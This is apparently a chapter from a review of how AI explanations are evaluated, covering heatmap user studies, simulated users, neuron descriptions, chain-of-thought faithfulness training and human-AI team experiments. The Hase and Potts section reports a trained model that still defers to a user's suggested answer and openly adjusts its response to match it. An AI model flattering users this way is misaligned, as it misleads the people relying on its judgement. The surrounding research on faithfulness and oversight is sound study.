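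An experimenter could test these reasons directly by keeping Qwen3-8B, the predictors and the form of the explanation fixed, and changing one thing at a time. One change would be to add routine behaviour to the open-ended cases. If explanations then began to help, the selection of surprising cases would be largely responsible for the conflict. Another would be to hide the full response from the predictors. If explanations helped only then, they were mostly repeating what the response already contained.

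## Replacing people with automatic scores or simulated users

Language models made most of the predictions in the recent experiments on self-explanations because they are fast and cheap, and functional metrics need no predictor. But a good score from either substitute matters only if the explanations would also help people. Researchers can check this by testing both people and the substitute on the same explanations, though few have done so.

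### Faithfulness scores and what people learn

A common functional metric for image explanations is the deletion score. A program removes pixels a few at a time, starting with those a feature attribution ranks highest, and records how fast the model's score for its chosen class falls. A fast fall suggests that the attribution found the pixels the model relies on. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) compared this score with how much people learned from six attribution methods that produce heatmaps.

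The researchers recruited 1,150 people online and kept about 720 after screening. Each person worked on one of three tasks. In the first, the model told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, it sorted leaves into two plant families that laypeople could not tell apart by shape. In the third, it often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and it had misclassified half of the images shown.

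Participants studied five images with the model's predictions, predicted its output on seven new images, and repeated this cycle twice. Six groups saw heatmaps while they studied, each from a different method. Another group saw no heatmaps, and a control group saw maps of whatever stands out visually in an image, regardless of the model. Nobody saw a heatmap on the test images. Each person was in only one group, so the effect of practice could not be mistaken for a benefit of the explanations, as it could in Hase and Bansal's before-and-after design.

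The table shows each group's accuracy divided by the accuracy of the group without heatmaps, so 1 means no benefit. On the huskies and wolves, for example, people averaged 61.6% without heatmaps and 82.5% with Grad-CAM, a ratio of 1.34. Figures in bold are significant improvements.

| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
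| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Faithfulness did not explain these results. Deletion scores did not predict that the heatmaps would fail on foxes, and on the other two tasks some of the least useful methods had the best scores. Colin and colleagues found a weak, possibly negative relationship between faithfulness and usefulness. But with only six methods per task, a single unusual method could distort the correlation.

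They suggest that heatmaps failed on foxes because they show which parts of an image influenced the model but not which features of those parts mattered. For example, a heatmap can mark the ears without showing which ear shape leads the model to predict a kit fox. Consistent with this, heatmaps helped less when the marked regions of the two classes looked more alike. The explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the failure, and heatmaps had failed on only one of the three tasks.

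The six kinds of heatmap also look different, so a more faithful one may have been harder to read. In March 2026, Baer and colleagues removed this complication by varying only how correct the heatmap was. They invented both the data and the AI. Each of their 200 participants saw curves of 200 points, in which a peak or valley 30 points long determined the AI's classification. The rest of the curve had bumps of similar size, so people needed the heatmap to find the right one. The experimenters shifted the heatmap sideways so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of that peak or valley. Even with a perfect heatmap, people still had to learn that peaks meant one class and valleys the other.

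After 20 curves with feedback, participants predicted the AI's classification of 20 more. They were right 69.0% of the time with fully correct heatmaps, 62.5% at 85% correctness, 54.4% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%. Guessing would give 50%. The drop from 85% to 70% correctness was significant. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with a confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Baer and colleagues could rule out a loss of 10 points or more between 70% and 55%.

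They interpret this pattern as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70% correctness, but a steady decline would look much the same. Accuracy fell by about 7 points at the first step and about 8 at the second, and was then so close to guessing that it could not fall much further.

Participants were also split in a way the averages don't show. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the curves correctly, while many others did little better than guessing. When the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 75% right. People's impressions of their own understanding changed less than their accuracy did. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood the AI, and 37% still agreed when the heatmaps were 55% correct, even though most people's predictions were then close to guessing.

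Correctness therefore matters when nothing else about the explanation changes. But a faithfulness score seems a poor way to choose between methods whose explanations differ in other ways. Baer and colleagues also knew the true region, which developers of real methods don't, so their results are about correctness itself, not the deletion score developers use to estimate it.

Functional metrics may be more useful for filtering out bad explanations than for replacing people. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, recommends checking that explanations are faithful before showing them to participants, since an experiment with unfaithful ones might measure only a placebo effect.

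*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, April 2026) also measured decisions. It compared eight ways of computing Shapley values, the game-theoretic scores that SHAP estimates. Its 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases. None of the eight versions reliably made decisions more accurate than no explanation did, though several made people more confident. Functional metrics had no positive association with people's ratings of clarity and confidence, and sparser explanations, which concentrate on fewer features, were associated with lower confidence. The audit doesn't show whether the metrics can predict good decisions, because it compared them only with ratings and because no version reliably improved accuracy, which left little improvement to predict.

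### Agents trained on what participants would see

Simulated users come closer to an experiment with people because they do the same task. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) proposed SimEvals in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*. The method trains a small machine-learning model, the agent, for each explanation method under consideration. For each question, the researcher pairs what a participant would see, such as an income record and its LIME weights, with the correct answer. The agent learns from some of these pairs and answers the rest. If agents do better with LIME than with SHAP, LIME's output contains more information about the question.

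Valerie Chen and colleagues compared agents with people on three questions. For the first, they used Hase and Bansal's human results on income records. For the other two, they ran their own experiments, each with 80 online workers in four groups. The agents for the first two questions had 16 training examples, about as many as the people had. In the table, a GAM is a model that adds up a separate effect for each feature.

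| Question | Explanation | Agent's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will the model predict? | LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 89.2% | 75.8% |
| | None | 82.3% | 70.7% |
| Would raising this feature raise the output? | LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 53.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 55.6% | 48.6% |
| Did the training data have an error? | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
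| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Prediction only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The agents' rankings match the human ones, except that the SHAP and GAM agents tie on the last question. But the match on the first question is weak evidence, because the agent saw the explanation of each input it was tested on. Hase and Bansal had withheld those explanations from people to prevent leakage. An agent could learn to add up LIME's weights, which is probably why it reached 100% accuracy once it had 100 training examples. The human figures also average over forward and counterfactual tests, while the agent did only forward simulation.

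The other two questions provide better evidence. Where one explanation gave agents a large advantage, it also gave people a significant advantage, even with only 20 people per group. Smaller differences in the agents' results, such as the one between SHAP and GAM on the second question, did not correspond to significant differences in people's results.

The agents were also far more accurate than people, partly because an agent trained on correct answers can learn to ignore a misleading explanation. People can easily misread a positive SHAP score as meaning that raising the feature would raise the output. People with SHAP were right less often than people with no explanation, though the difference was not significant. If SHAP did mislead people, testing with a well-trained agent would not have revealed it. Valerie Chen and colleagues deliberately left out human biases, and they recommend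 using agents to choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace those tests.

Even for this purpose, a negative result is not conclusive. An explanation that would help a person might not help a very capable agent, just as it might not help the ideal decision-maker in Guo and colleagues' proof.

*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) compared SimEvals with an existing user study on fraud detection. Neither found a significant difference between three explanation methods. However, the user study had limited statistical power, and two evaluations can easily agree when neither detects a difference.

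### Language models as simulated users

A language model can simulate a user from a prompt alone, without training for each explanation method. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to predict how two small language models would answer yes-or-no questions on 12 topics related to safety, such as power seeking and hiring decisions. The prompt for each test question included ten similar questions and the target model's probability of answering yes to each, with or without explanations. It never included an explanation of the test question. Test questions also contained phrases absent from the examples, which made it harder to succeed by copying the answer to a similar question.

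If the target model answers yes with probability *y* and the predictor's estimate is *ŷ*, the error on that question is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

error = *y* ln(*y*/*ŷ*) + (1 − *y*) ln((1 − *y*)/(1 − *ŷ*))

A perfect estimate scores 0. An estimate of 60% when the true probability is 80% scores about 0.09.

Without explanations, GPT-4's average error was 0.10 for one target model and 0.08 for the other. Mills and colleagues tried four kinds of explanation: the target model's own reasons, similar questions with different answers, and two kinds of feature attribution. With these, the average error was 0.09 to 0.10 for the first model and 0.08 to 0.10 for the second, so no method was reliably better than no explanation.

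To check whether GPT-4 could use explanations at all, the researchers replaced the target model with a simple formula and wrote explanations that they knew to be informative. A vague description of the formula reduced GPT-4's error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights reduced it to 0.16. GPT-4 could therefore use a good explanation, at least of a very simple model.

They also had ten people, working 40 hours each, respond to 1,848 prompts on five of the topics for one target model, with the same ten examples that GPT-4 had seen. Overall, no explanation method clearly beat the control for people either. On hiring decisions, the target model's own reasons and the highlighted words helped people but not GPT-4, whose error there was only 0.02 without any explanation. GPT-4 also predicted better than people on almost every topic, so it often had less to gain from explanations. The human data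 support the overall null result, but we can't tell from them whether GPT-4 would rank useful methods as people do, because there was no clear ranking to reproduce.

In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) ranked concept-based explanation methods without collecting human data. These methods look for recurring patterns in a model's activations and describe each in a few words. For a model that guesses people's professions from short biographies, one concept might be "surgery, operation, procedure". Language models acting as users read the explanations and predicted the target model's outputs. With GPT-4o-mini as the user, the researchers ran 24,560 versions of the experiment for about $7.

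Non-negative matrix factorisation, which builds each activation by adding concepts and never subtracting them, ranked best of five ways to extract concepts. Two other methods did worse than no explanation. When the researchers repeated a subset of the experiments with two Gemini models, the three rankings differed only by neighbouring methods swapping places. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on one language model, but all three models could differ from people in the same way. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that there is no proof that people would produce a similar ranking.

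A simulated user can succeed without the explanation, as one of their results shows. When the classes had their real names, such as "surgeon", explanations made no significant difference, apparently because GPT-4o-mini classified the texts by itself. Explanations helped only after the researchers replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0". People also use what they already know, but they may not know the same things as the model or rely on them to the same extent.

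Poché and colleagues cite *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024) in support of using LLMs as simulated users. That paper repeated a user study of counterfactual and causal explanations with LLMs as participants. The LLMs reproduced most of the original conclusions, but the results varied depending on which model was used and whether it had a memory.

Research on other tasks has been less encouraging. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, found that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did not accurately simulate the behaviour of 30 people. In *What Would GPT Click* (2026), language models took the place of people in twelve studies of where users first click on a screen, and three pretest runs gave almost identical results. Running a simulated user a thousand times would therefore be unlikely to reveal differences between people,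 such as the split among Baer and colleagues' participants, some of whom learned to use a correct heatmap while others learned almost nothing.

### Scoring descriptions of a model's parts

Researchers also use simulation to score descriptions of individual neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills et al., 2023), GPT-4 read passages marked with a GPT-2 neuron's activation on each word and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. A simulator then used only the description to predict the neuron's activations on other text. The score depends on how well the predicted and actual activations correlate. For example, if the description is "months of the year", the simulator will predict a high activation on the month "March" but a low one on the verb "march", so the score will be lower if the neuron responds to both.

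This is forward simulation with a neuron in place of the whole model. The researchers also had contractors write and evaluate explanations. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4's explanations were worse than people's. Bau Lab's review of such methods, *Automated Interpretability*, reports that simulators improved with size but had not reached human performance. A low score could therefore mean that the explanation was bad or that the simulator failed to apply it. In one layer, the average score was only 0.147.

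Costs have since fallen sharply. In 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that it could interpret 1.5 million features of GPT-2 for $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. It also found that descriptions written by language models resembled those written by people. But this resemblance doesn't show that the descriptions help anyone predict what the model will do. The activation-reading tools in Karvonen and colleagues' August 2026 study didn't help people make such predictions.

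### Training a model to be predictable

Developers can also use an automatic score as a training signal. In February 2026, Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, presented a way to train models to write chains of thought that help a simulator predict their answers. Most of their experiments used questions with two possible answers and an added cue, such as the Stanford professor's supposed opinion. Training goes through these steps:

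1. The target model answers the question with the cue and again without it.
2. A second language model, the simulator, reads the question with the cue, the chain of thought and the answer. It then predicts the answer to the question without the cue.
3. If the prediction is right, the chain of thought counts as faithful. If it is wrong, an untrained copy of the target model rewrites the chain of thought to state the cue's influence. It makes up to ten attempts, until the simulator predicts correctly.
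4. Training makes the faithful chains of thought more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely. Cases in which the chain of thought changed whether the simulator was right count for more.

The model may keep deferring to the professor as long as its chain of thought reveals this. In one test, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut and suggested that the answer was no. Before training, the model agreed and gave its own reasons. After training, it still agreed, but it first argued that the act was wrong and then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

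Few answers depend on the cue, so a simulator that never suspects an influence can still be right most of the time. Hase and Potts therefore use the geometric mean of two rates:

G-mean = √(recall × specificity)

Recall is the share of influenced answers that the simulator identifies, and specificity is the share of other answers that it correctly treats as uninfluenced. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, training the model gpt-oss-120b raised recall from 12% to 87% while false alarms stayed below 3%. Assuming a false-alarm rate of 3%, G-mean, the geometric mean of recall and specificity, rose from about 34% to 92%. Across four datasets, the improvement was 31 to 48 points. Training worked far better than telling models to give faithful reasoning, and it improved results on kinds of cue absent from the training data.

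The gains were much smaller on more general follow-up questions, such as the same question about a different substance. Hase and Potts kept only follow-ups where the simulator's own answer differed from the target model's, so that the simulator would need the chain of thought. The simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, it rose just as much for a simulator that didn't see the chain of thought, so the model's answers had become easier to predict but its reasoning was no more informative. On the other two, the simulatability gain rose from 1.5 to 2.4 points and from 1.5 to 3 points. There was no improvement on a fifth dataset, which tests general knowledge.

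Training also did little for cues against an answer, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. G-mean rose from 53% to 57% on these cues, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% on cues in favour of an answer. Training on cues did not help with general follow-ups, or vice versa. The models seem to have learned to report a particular kind of influence rather than to describe their reasoning in general.

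Another experiment suggests a reason. When the cue appeared only in the follow-up question, the trained model discussed cues in advance, but without information about which one would appear. A chain of thought has limited room, so it can't cover every change a reader might ask about.

### Does text that helps a simulator help a person?

Hase and Potts measured these gains with language models as simulators. For cues, people would probably benefit too, since a plain statement that the model is deferring to the user is as clear to a person as to a simulator. The reward also depends on the target model's real answers, so an explanation gets no reward for merely sounding plausible.

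There is less reason to expect people to benefit from the general follow-ups. The reward depends only on whether a particular simulator predicts correctly after reading the chain of thought, not on whether the text is short or easy to follow. Reinforcement learning without rewriting lengthened the average chain of thought from 137 to 187 words, while the version with rewriting left it at 133. A language model can easily process the longer text, but people may skim it. Training could also favour wording that one simulator happens to interpret correctly but a person would not.

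Earlier comparisons also give reason for caution about simulated users. In Hong and Roth's experiment, explanations helped language models more than people. In the August 2026 study, the trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, so it matters which kind of predictor a person resembles.

A direct test would show people chains of thought from before and after training and ask them to predict the model's answer to the same follow-up question. For cues, a small experiment could detect gains as large as those measured with the simulators. Reliably detecting a gain of 2 points would require more than 7,000 independent predictions in each group.

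### Checking a substitute against people

Testing people on part of the material can be affordable. Colin and colleagues put the cost of evaluating one method on one of their tasks at about $50. Experts cost far more, so replacing them would save the most. The experiments above suggest the following procedure.

1. Decide what the substitute is for. To screen out useless methods, it only has to be right about which ones don't help people. To choose the best method, it has to rank them as people would, and to estimate a benefit, it has to get the size right as well.

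2. Choose test items at random from the full set, and randomly assign people to the candidate explanations or to none. Add an irrelevant explanation, like Colin and colleagues' control map, and one that is known to be informative, like the exact weights that GPT-4 received. If no explanation in the experiment helps anyone, people and the substitute may agree only because neither detected a benefit.

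3. Give people and the substitute the same examples and instructions, and the same access to explanations during the test. Either let both abstain or require both to answer.

4. Compare the simulatability gains for each method and topic, not just the overall accuracies. Then divide the people into two random halves and see how closely the halves agree. If they rank the methods differently, the human data are too noisy to show whether the substitute's ranking is right.

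5. Use the human results to correct the substitute's estimate for the full set:

   estimated human gain = substitute's gain on all items + (people's gain − substitute's gain on the items people saw)

If explanations help a language model by 12 points over 10,000 items and by 13 points on the 300 that people also saw, where they help people by 5, the estimated gain for people over all the items is 12 + (5 − 13) = 4 points. If the 300 items are a random sample, this estimate is right on average even when the model is a badly biased substitute for people. It is more precise than the human data alone only if explanations tend to help the model on the same items where they help people.

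6. Repeat the check when the target model, the type of explanation or the substitute changes, and always after training on the substitute's score. Training selects text that does well with the substitute, so agreement with people on ordinary explanations may not carry over to the new ones.

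## Designing a human-AI team experiment and reading its result

Simulation tests don't show whether explanations improve decisions. Testing that requires having people make the decisions, and how the result looks depends heavily on the comparison.

### Conditions and comparisons

Complementary performance has a simple formula:

complementary performance = team accuracy − max(human-alone accuracy, AI-alone accuracy)

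In the earlier example, where people scored 60%, the AI 80% and the team 75%, it is −5 points. An experiment on explanations needs four conditions, all with the same cases:

1. People decide alone.
2. The AI decides alone. This takes no participants, because the experimenter only has to score the model's predictions.
3. People decide with the AI's advice and its confidence, such as "positive, 87% sure".
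4. People decide with the same advice and confidence, plus an explanation.

The experimenter assigns participants to their conditions at random and gives everyone the same pay and feedback. Each comparison then answers a different question.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Team with advice and confidence, minus human alone | Human augmentation from the advice |
| Either team, minus the better of human alone and AI alone | Complementary performance |
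| Team with explanations, minus team with advice and confidence | The contribution of the explanation |

Only the comparison between the two teams isolates the explanation's effect. Showing both teams the AI's confidence makes the test stricter. Most models can easily provide a confidence score, and it tends to be lower when they are wrong, so an explanation is worth reading only if it adds something to that score. Measuring the effect of the confidence score as well requires another group that sees only the prediction.

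The formula has a small bias against the team. When people and the AI are about equally accurate, which of them scores higher in a given experiment depends partly on chance, and using the higher score makes the team's baseline slightly too high. The bias shrinks as more people take part.

### An experiment with evenly matched partners

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reviewed eight studies in which people made better decisions with an AI that came with explanations. None of the teams reached complementary performance. The table shows the four studies that measured accuracy as a percentage for people alone, the AI alone and the team. The last is Buçinca and colleagues' experiment with photographs of meals.

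| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team | Complementary performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews, one study | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% | −12.4 |
| Fake hotel reviews, another study | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% | −12.3 |
| Income category | 65% | 75% | 73% | −2 |
| Fat content of meals | 46% | 75% | 74% | −1 |

In the second row, the AI's help raised people's accuracy by more than 19 points. But the AI alone was 12 points more accurate than people working with it, so anyone who only wanted to identify fake reviews should have let the AI do it. Bansal and colleagues suspected that teams had little chance of outperforming the AI in these experiments. The AI was so much better than people that they might seldom have been able to spot its mistakes, and the incentives may have encouraged people to always trust it or never trust it.

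They therefore designed an experiment in which people and the AI, a 2019 language model called RoBERTa, were about equally accurate. The tasks were to judge whether beer reviews and book reviews were positive or negative, and to answer multiple-choice logic questions from the American law school admission test. In pilot studies, unaided people scored 87% on beer reviews, 85% on book reviews and 67% on logic questions. The researchers then picked 50 reviews of each kind on which the AI was right 84% of the time, and 20 logic questions on which it was right 65% of the time. They recruited 1,626 online workers and analysed data from about 100 people in each condition.

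For the reviews, LIME highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. One version highlighted words for the AI's answer only, and another also highlighted words for the opposite answer. An adaptive version showed both sides only when the AI's confidence was below its median. One of the researchers also chose highlights by hand, as an upper limit on quality. For the logic questions, no automatic method gave reasonable explanations, so the researchers wrote short arguments based on a test-preparation book. The handmade explanations supported an answer without describing how the AI had reached it, so they test whether a good argument helps people decide, not whether insight into the model does.

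Participants learned the right answer after every item, and their pay rewarded beating the AI. For reviews, they earned 5 cents per correct answer, plus a bonus of 50 cents if they scored above 90% or a dollar if they scored above 95%. Someone who copied the AI would have scored 84% and earned neither bonus. The scheme for the logic questions gave less incentive to beat the AI, because copying it was enough to pass two of the three bonus thresholds (30%, 50% and 85%).

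On beer reviews, the results were:

| Condition | Accuracy | Compared with the better party alone |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 82% | |
| AI alone | 84% | |
| Team with advice and confidence | 89% | +5 |
| Team with explanations of the AI's answer | 88% | +4 |

Both teams achieved complementary performance, but the explanation's estimated effect was −1 point, which was not significantly different from zero (p = .24). Given about 100 people per group and the spread of scores that Bansal and colleagues reported, the 95% confidence interval for that effect is roughly −2.5 to +0.6 points, so a benefit of even one point is unlikely.

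The other two tasks followed the same pattern. Every team beat both people working alone and the AI working alone, and no kind of explanation, handmade or automatic, was significantly better than the confidence score. Explanations mostly made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

The choice of reviews may have helped the teams win. The researchers removed ambiguous reviews, so the AI's remaining mistakes were on reviews that careful readers could judge correctly. People might catch fewer of its mistakes on an ordinary sample. This affects the size of the teams' advantage more than the comparison between teams, since all the teams saw the same reviews.

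### How much room for improvement there was

When the person and the AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is right, so a team that settled every disagreement correctly would fail only when both were wrong. On beer reviews, people were wrong 18% of the time and the AI 16%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.18 × 0.16 = 2.9% of reviews, and at least one would be right on 97%. The team with confidence scores reached 89%, which is 5 points above the AI's 84%, out of a possible 13.

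But errors are rarely independent. A sarcastic review can fool both a hurried reader and a language model, and each shared error lowers the limit. If the AI is wrong on 16 of 100 reviews and the person is also wrong on 10 of those, at least one of them is right on only 90. The error correlation ρ measures this overlap. It is 0 when the AI's errors are no more common on the reviews the person gets wrong, and it rises towards 1 as the two make the same mistakes. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the probability that both are wrong, where *e<sub>H</sub>* and *e<sub>A</sub>* are the error rates of the human and the AI:

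P(both wrong) = *e<sub>H</sub>e<sub>A</sub>* + ρ √(*e<sub>H</sub>*(1 − *e<sub>H</sub>*) *e<sub>A</sub>*(1 − *e<sub>A</sub>*))

Applied to the beer reviews, the formula gives these figures:

| Error correlation | At least one party right | Reviews on which they disagree | Disagreements to settle correctly to match the AI | Disagreements to settle correctly to reach 89% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 28% | 54% | 71% |
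| 0.3 | 93% | 20% | 55% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 14% | 57% | 92% |
| 0.7 | 87% | 9% | 62% | Impossible |

When people and the AI make more of the same errors, they disagree less often, so the team has to settle a larger share of the disagreements correctly to get the same score. The team could not score 89% if the correlation between their errors were above about 0.58, unless people sometimes rejected an answer that they and the AI would both have given. The correlation on beer reviews was therefore probably below 0.58.

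Bansal and colleagues attributed the AI's small benefit on book reviews to errors it shared with people. Showing people the AI's advice and its confidence raised accuracy on book reviews by only 2.2% of the unaided level, compared with 20.1% on the logic questions. The researchers plotted how often unaided people got each item right and marked the items the AI got wrong. Few book reviews were hard for people and easy for the AI, so even perfect use of its advice could not have raised accuracy much. This overlap was not apparent from accuracy in the pilot studies, because people and the AI were as closely matched on book reviews as on beer reviews.

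An experimenter can make the same check before recruiting most of the participants. A pilot group without AI shows which cases people get wrong, and running the model shows which ones it gets wrong. If the AI alone is right on 85% of cases, and either the person or the AI (or both) is right on 86%, no explanation can do much for complementary performance, and the experimenter should choose other cases.

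The limit applies only when the team has to choose one of the two answers. When the answers are numbers, combining them can give a more accurate answer on a single case than either the person or the AI gave. If a flat is worth $1.0 million and the person says $0.9 million while the AI says $1.1 million, the average is exactly right.

### When a team can win

Whether a team uses the room it has depends on what people do when they disagree with the AI. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, sort cases by whether the person's own judgement, the AI's advice and the final decision were right. If people keep their answer whenever the AI agrees with it, the team's advantage over each party comes down to a subtraction:

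team − AI = AI errors that the person corrects − right AI answers that the person rejects

team − human = human errors that the AI corrects − right human answers that the person abandons for the AI's

Suppose a person's errors on 100 beer reviews are independent of an AI's. Both are right on 69 reviews, both are wrong on 3, only the person is right on 13, and only the AI is right on 15. If the team's final decision is right on 10 of the 13 and 12 of the 15, the team scores 69 + 10 + 12 = 91. It beats the AI by 7 points because it gets right 10 reviews that the AI got wrong and gets wrong 3 that the AI got right. It beats the person by 9 points, since the same counts are 12 and 3.

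To count these cases, the experimenter needs to know what each person would have decided without the AI. The simplest way is to ask for an answer before showing the AI's advice, but this can change the result. In the apartment-price experiments, seeing the model's coefficients made people worse at correcting a badly wrong price, but not when they had first valued the apartment themselves.

The subtraction also shows why a very strong AI is hard to improve on. Suppose the AI is right 98% of the time, the person is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, the AI is wrong and the person right in 16, while the AI is right and the person wrong in 196. Even if the person catches all 16 mistakes, the team outperforms the AI only if the person rejects its correct answer in fewer than 16 of the 196 cases, or about 8%. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues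 found that a large advantage for the AI can also discourage people from correcting it, which they call the dominance trap. Teams could still outperform the AI when people showed some bias towards its advice, as long as the person and the AI tended to make mistakes on different cases.

In May 2026, Dongxin Guo and colleagues proposed that when the correlation between two parties' errors exceeds a certain limit, no rule for combining their answers and confidence can beat the more accurate party. For equally accurate parties, they put the limit at roughly their accuracy, so two parties who are each right 80% of the time would need an error correlation below about 0.8 to do better together than alone.

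That figure is unreliable. A footnote restricts the approximation to accuracies near 50%, and at 80% their own formula gives a limit of 3.2, although no correlation can exceed 1. There is also a more basic objection. Two equally accurate parties are each right in half of their disagreements, so any confidence signal that picks the right one more than half of the time produces a gain, however rare the disagreements are. The steps of their proof support a more modest rule for yes-or-no questions:

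gain over the better party = disagreement rate × (share of disagreements settled correctly − share in which the better party is right)

Shared errors make the gain small because the human and the AI disagree less often. Guo, Wu and Yiu argue that shared errors also make the remaining disagreements harder to settle, because these tend to be cases where both are unsure.

Their data roughly fit this rule. They combined people's recorded answers to image questions with the predictions of 20 models, weighting each by confidence. Pairs below their estimated limit beat the better party by 4.2 points on average, while pairs above it gained 0.3 points, which was not significant. They report 4,000 pairs, but 145 people and 20 models can form only 2,900, so the exact numbers need checking. Nobody in this analysis saw the AI's advice, because a formula combined the answers. People may combine them less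 well, or may do better by discussing a case and finding an answer that neither party had.

One way people do worse is by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a blood test result makes a disease four times as likely to be present as absent. A doctor who has seen the result puts the chance of disease at 80%, and so does an AI that has seen only the same result. If the doctor treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, the doctor will multiply the two odds to get 16 to 1 and become 94% sure, although the AI has added no new evidence.

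Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model this mistake mathematically in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. In the model, the benefit of advice is the value of what the AI adds to the person's knowledge, minus the harm from combining the two badly. When the AI mostly has different information, people with AI do better than either alone until the AI becomes strong enough to do better by itself. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes people's decisions worse, a better one produces complementary performance, and a very strong one does best without the person. With high overlap, the team is never the best option, however strong the AI is.

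In all three cases, the AI alone eventually performs best if it keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. That conclusion comes from a model in which people make one particular mistake, so it is not a forecast. But it suggests that explanations could help by preventing that mistake, which researchers could test. For example, an explanation that read "based on the blood test" might stop the doctor's double counting, even if it revealed nothing else about the AI.

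### What the pooled experiments show

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. Since some measure accuracy and others measure time or quality, it needs a common unit, and the two largest on human-AI teams use Hedges' *g*:

*g* = (team average − baseline average) / standard deviation × a correction for small samples

The standard deviation describes how much individual scores vary. On beer reviews, the team with confidence scores scored 7 points higher than people alone, and the pooled standard deviation was about 7.3 points, so *g* is about 0.96. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The same 7 points would give a *g* of about 0.5 if people's scores varied twice as much, so *g* can't be read as percentage points.

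*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which used non-generative AI. *AutoAnalysis*, published by the same researchers in October 2026, covers generative AI and updates itself as new studies appear. AI agents search for papers, decide which ones qualify and extract the numbers. Its studies hardly overlap with those in the 2024 paper, but the results are similar.

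| | 2024 meta-analysis | AutoAnalysis, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Team against humans alone | *g* = 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | *g* = 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Effects behind that figure | 370 | 1,955, from 420 papers |
| Team against the better party | *g* = −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | *g* = −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effects behind that figure | 370 | 171 |

On average, AI helped people, but the human-AI team did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Researchers measured the AI alone for only 171 of the 1,955 effects, even though this measurement is needed to test for complementary performance and usually takes no extra participants.

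The more recent figure comparing teams with the better party is also less secure. It comes from 54 experiments, and removing eight outliers shrinks it to −0.20, though it stays significant. The figure comparing teams with humans alone may be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger benefits, which can happen when researchers publish mainly their successes. A second AI agent rechecked the numbers that the automated method extracted from 30 papers and found no mistakes, but it might miss the same errors as the agents it checked.

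The effects behind these averages vary widely. In the 2024 data, 140 of the 315 effects for accuracy in decision tasks were positive, so teams were more accurate than both the person and the AI alone in 44% of comparisons, though not always significantly. The strongest predictor of the effect was whether the person or the AI was better alone. The team's *g* relative to the better party was 0.46 when people were better and −0.54 when the AI was better.

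Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. On photographs of birds, people alone scored 81% and the team 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the team 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

But part of the pattern follows from the design, because a person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems. Someone who ignored the AI completely would match the better party when people were better, but do worse when the AI was better. Good judgement about the AI's advice may still explain why the bird team gained 9 points instead of none.

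Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 data. Compared with the better party, *g* was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without them. In *AutoAnalysis*, explanations were associated with more human augmentation (p = 0.002), but this is weak evidence that they help. The researchers tested many features of the experiments in separate analyses, which they call exploratory, and did not correct for the number of tests. Experiments with explanations may also have differed from the rest in other ways, such as having a stronger AI or an easier task. Even if explanations did cause the extra augmentation, it would not amount to complementary performance.

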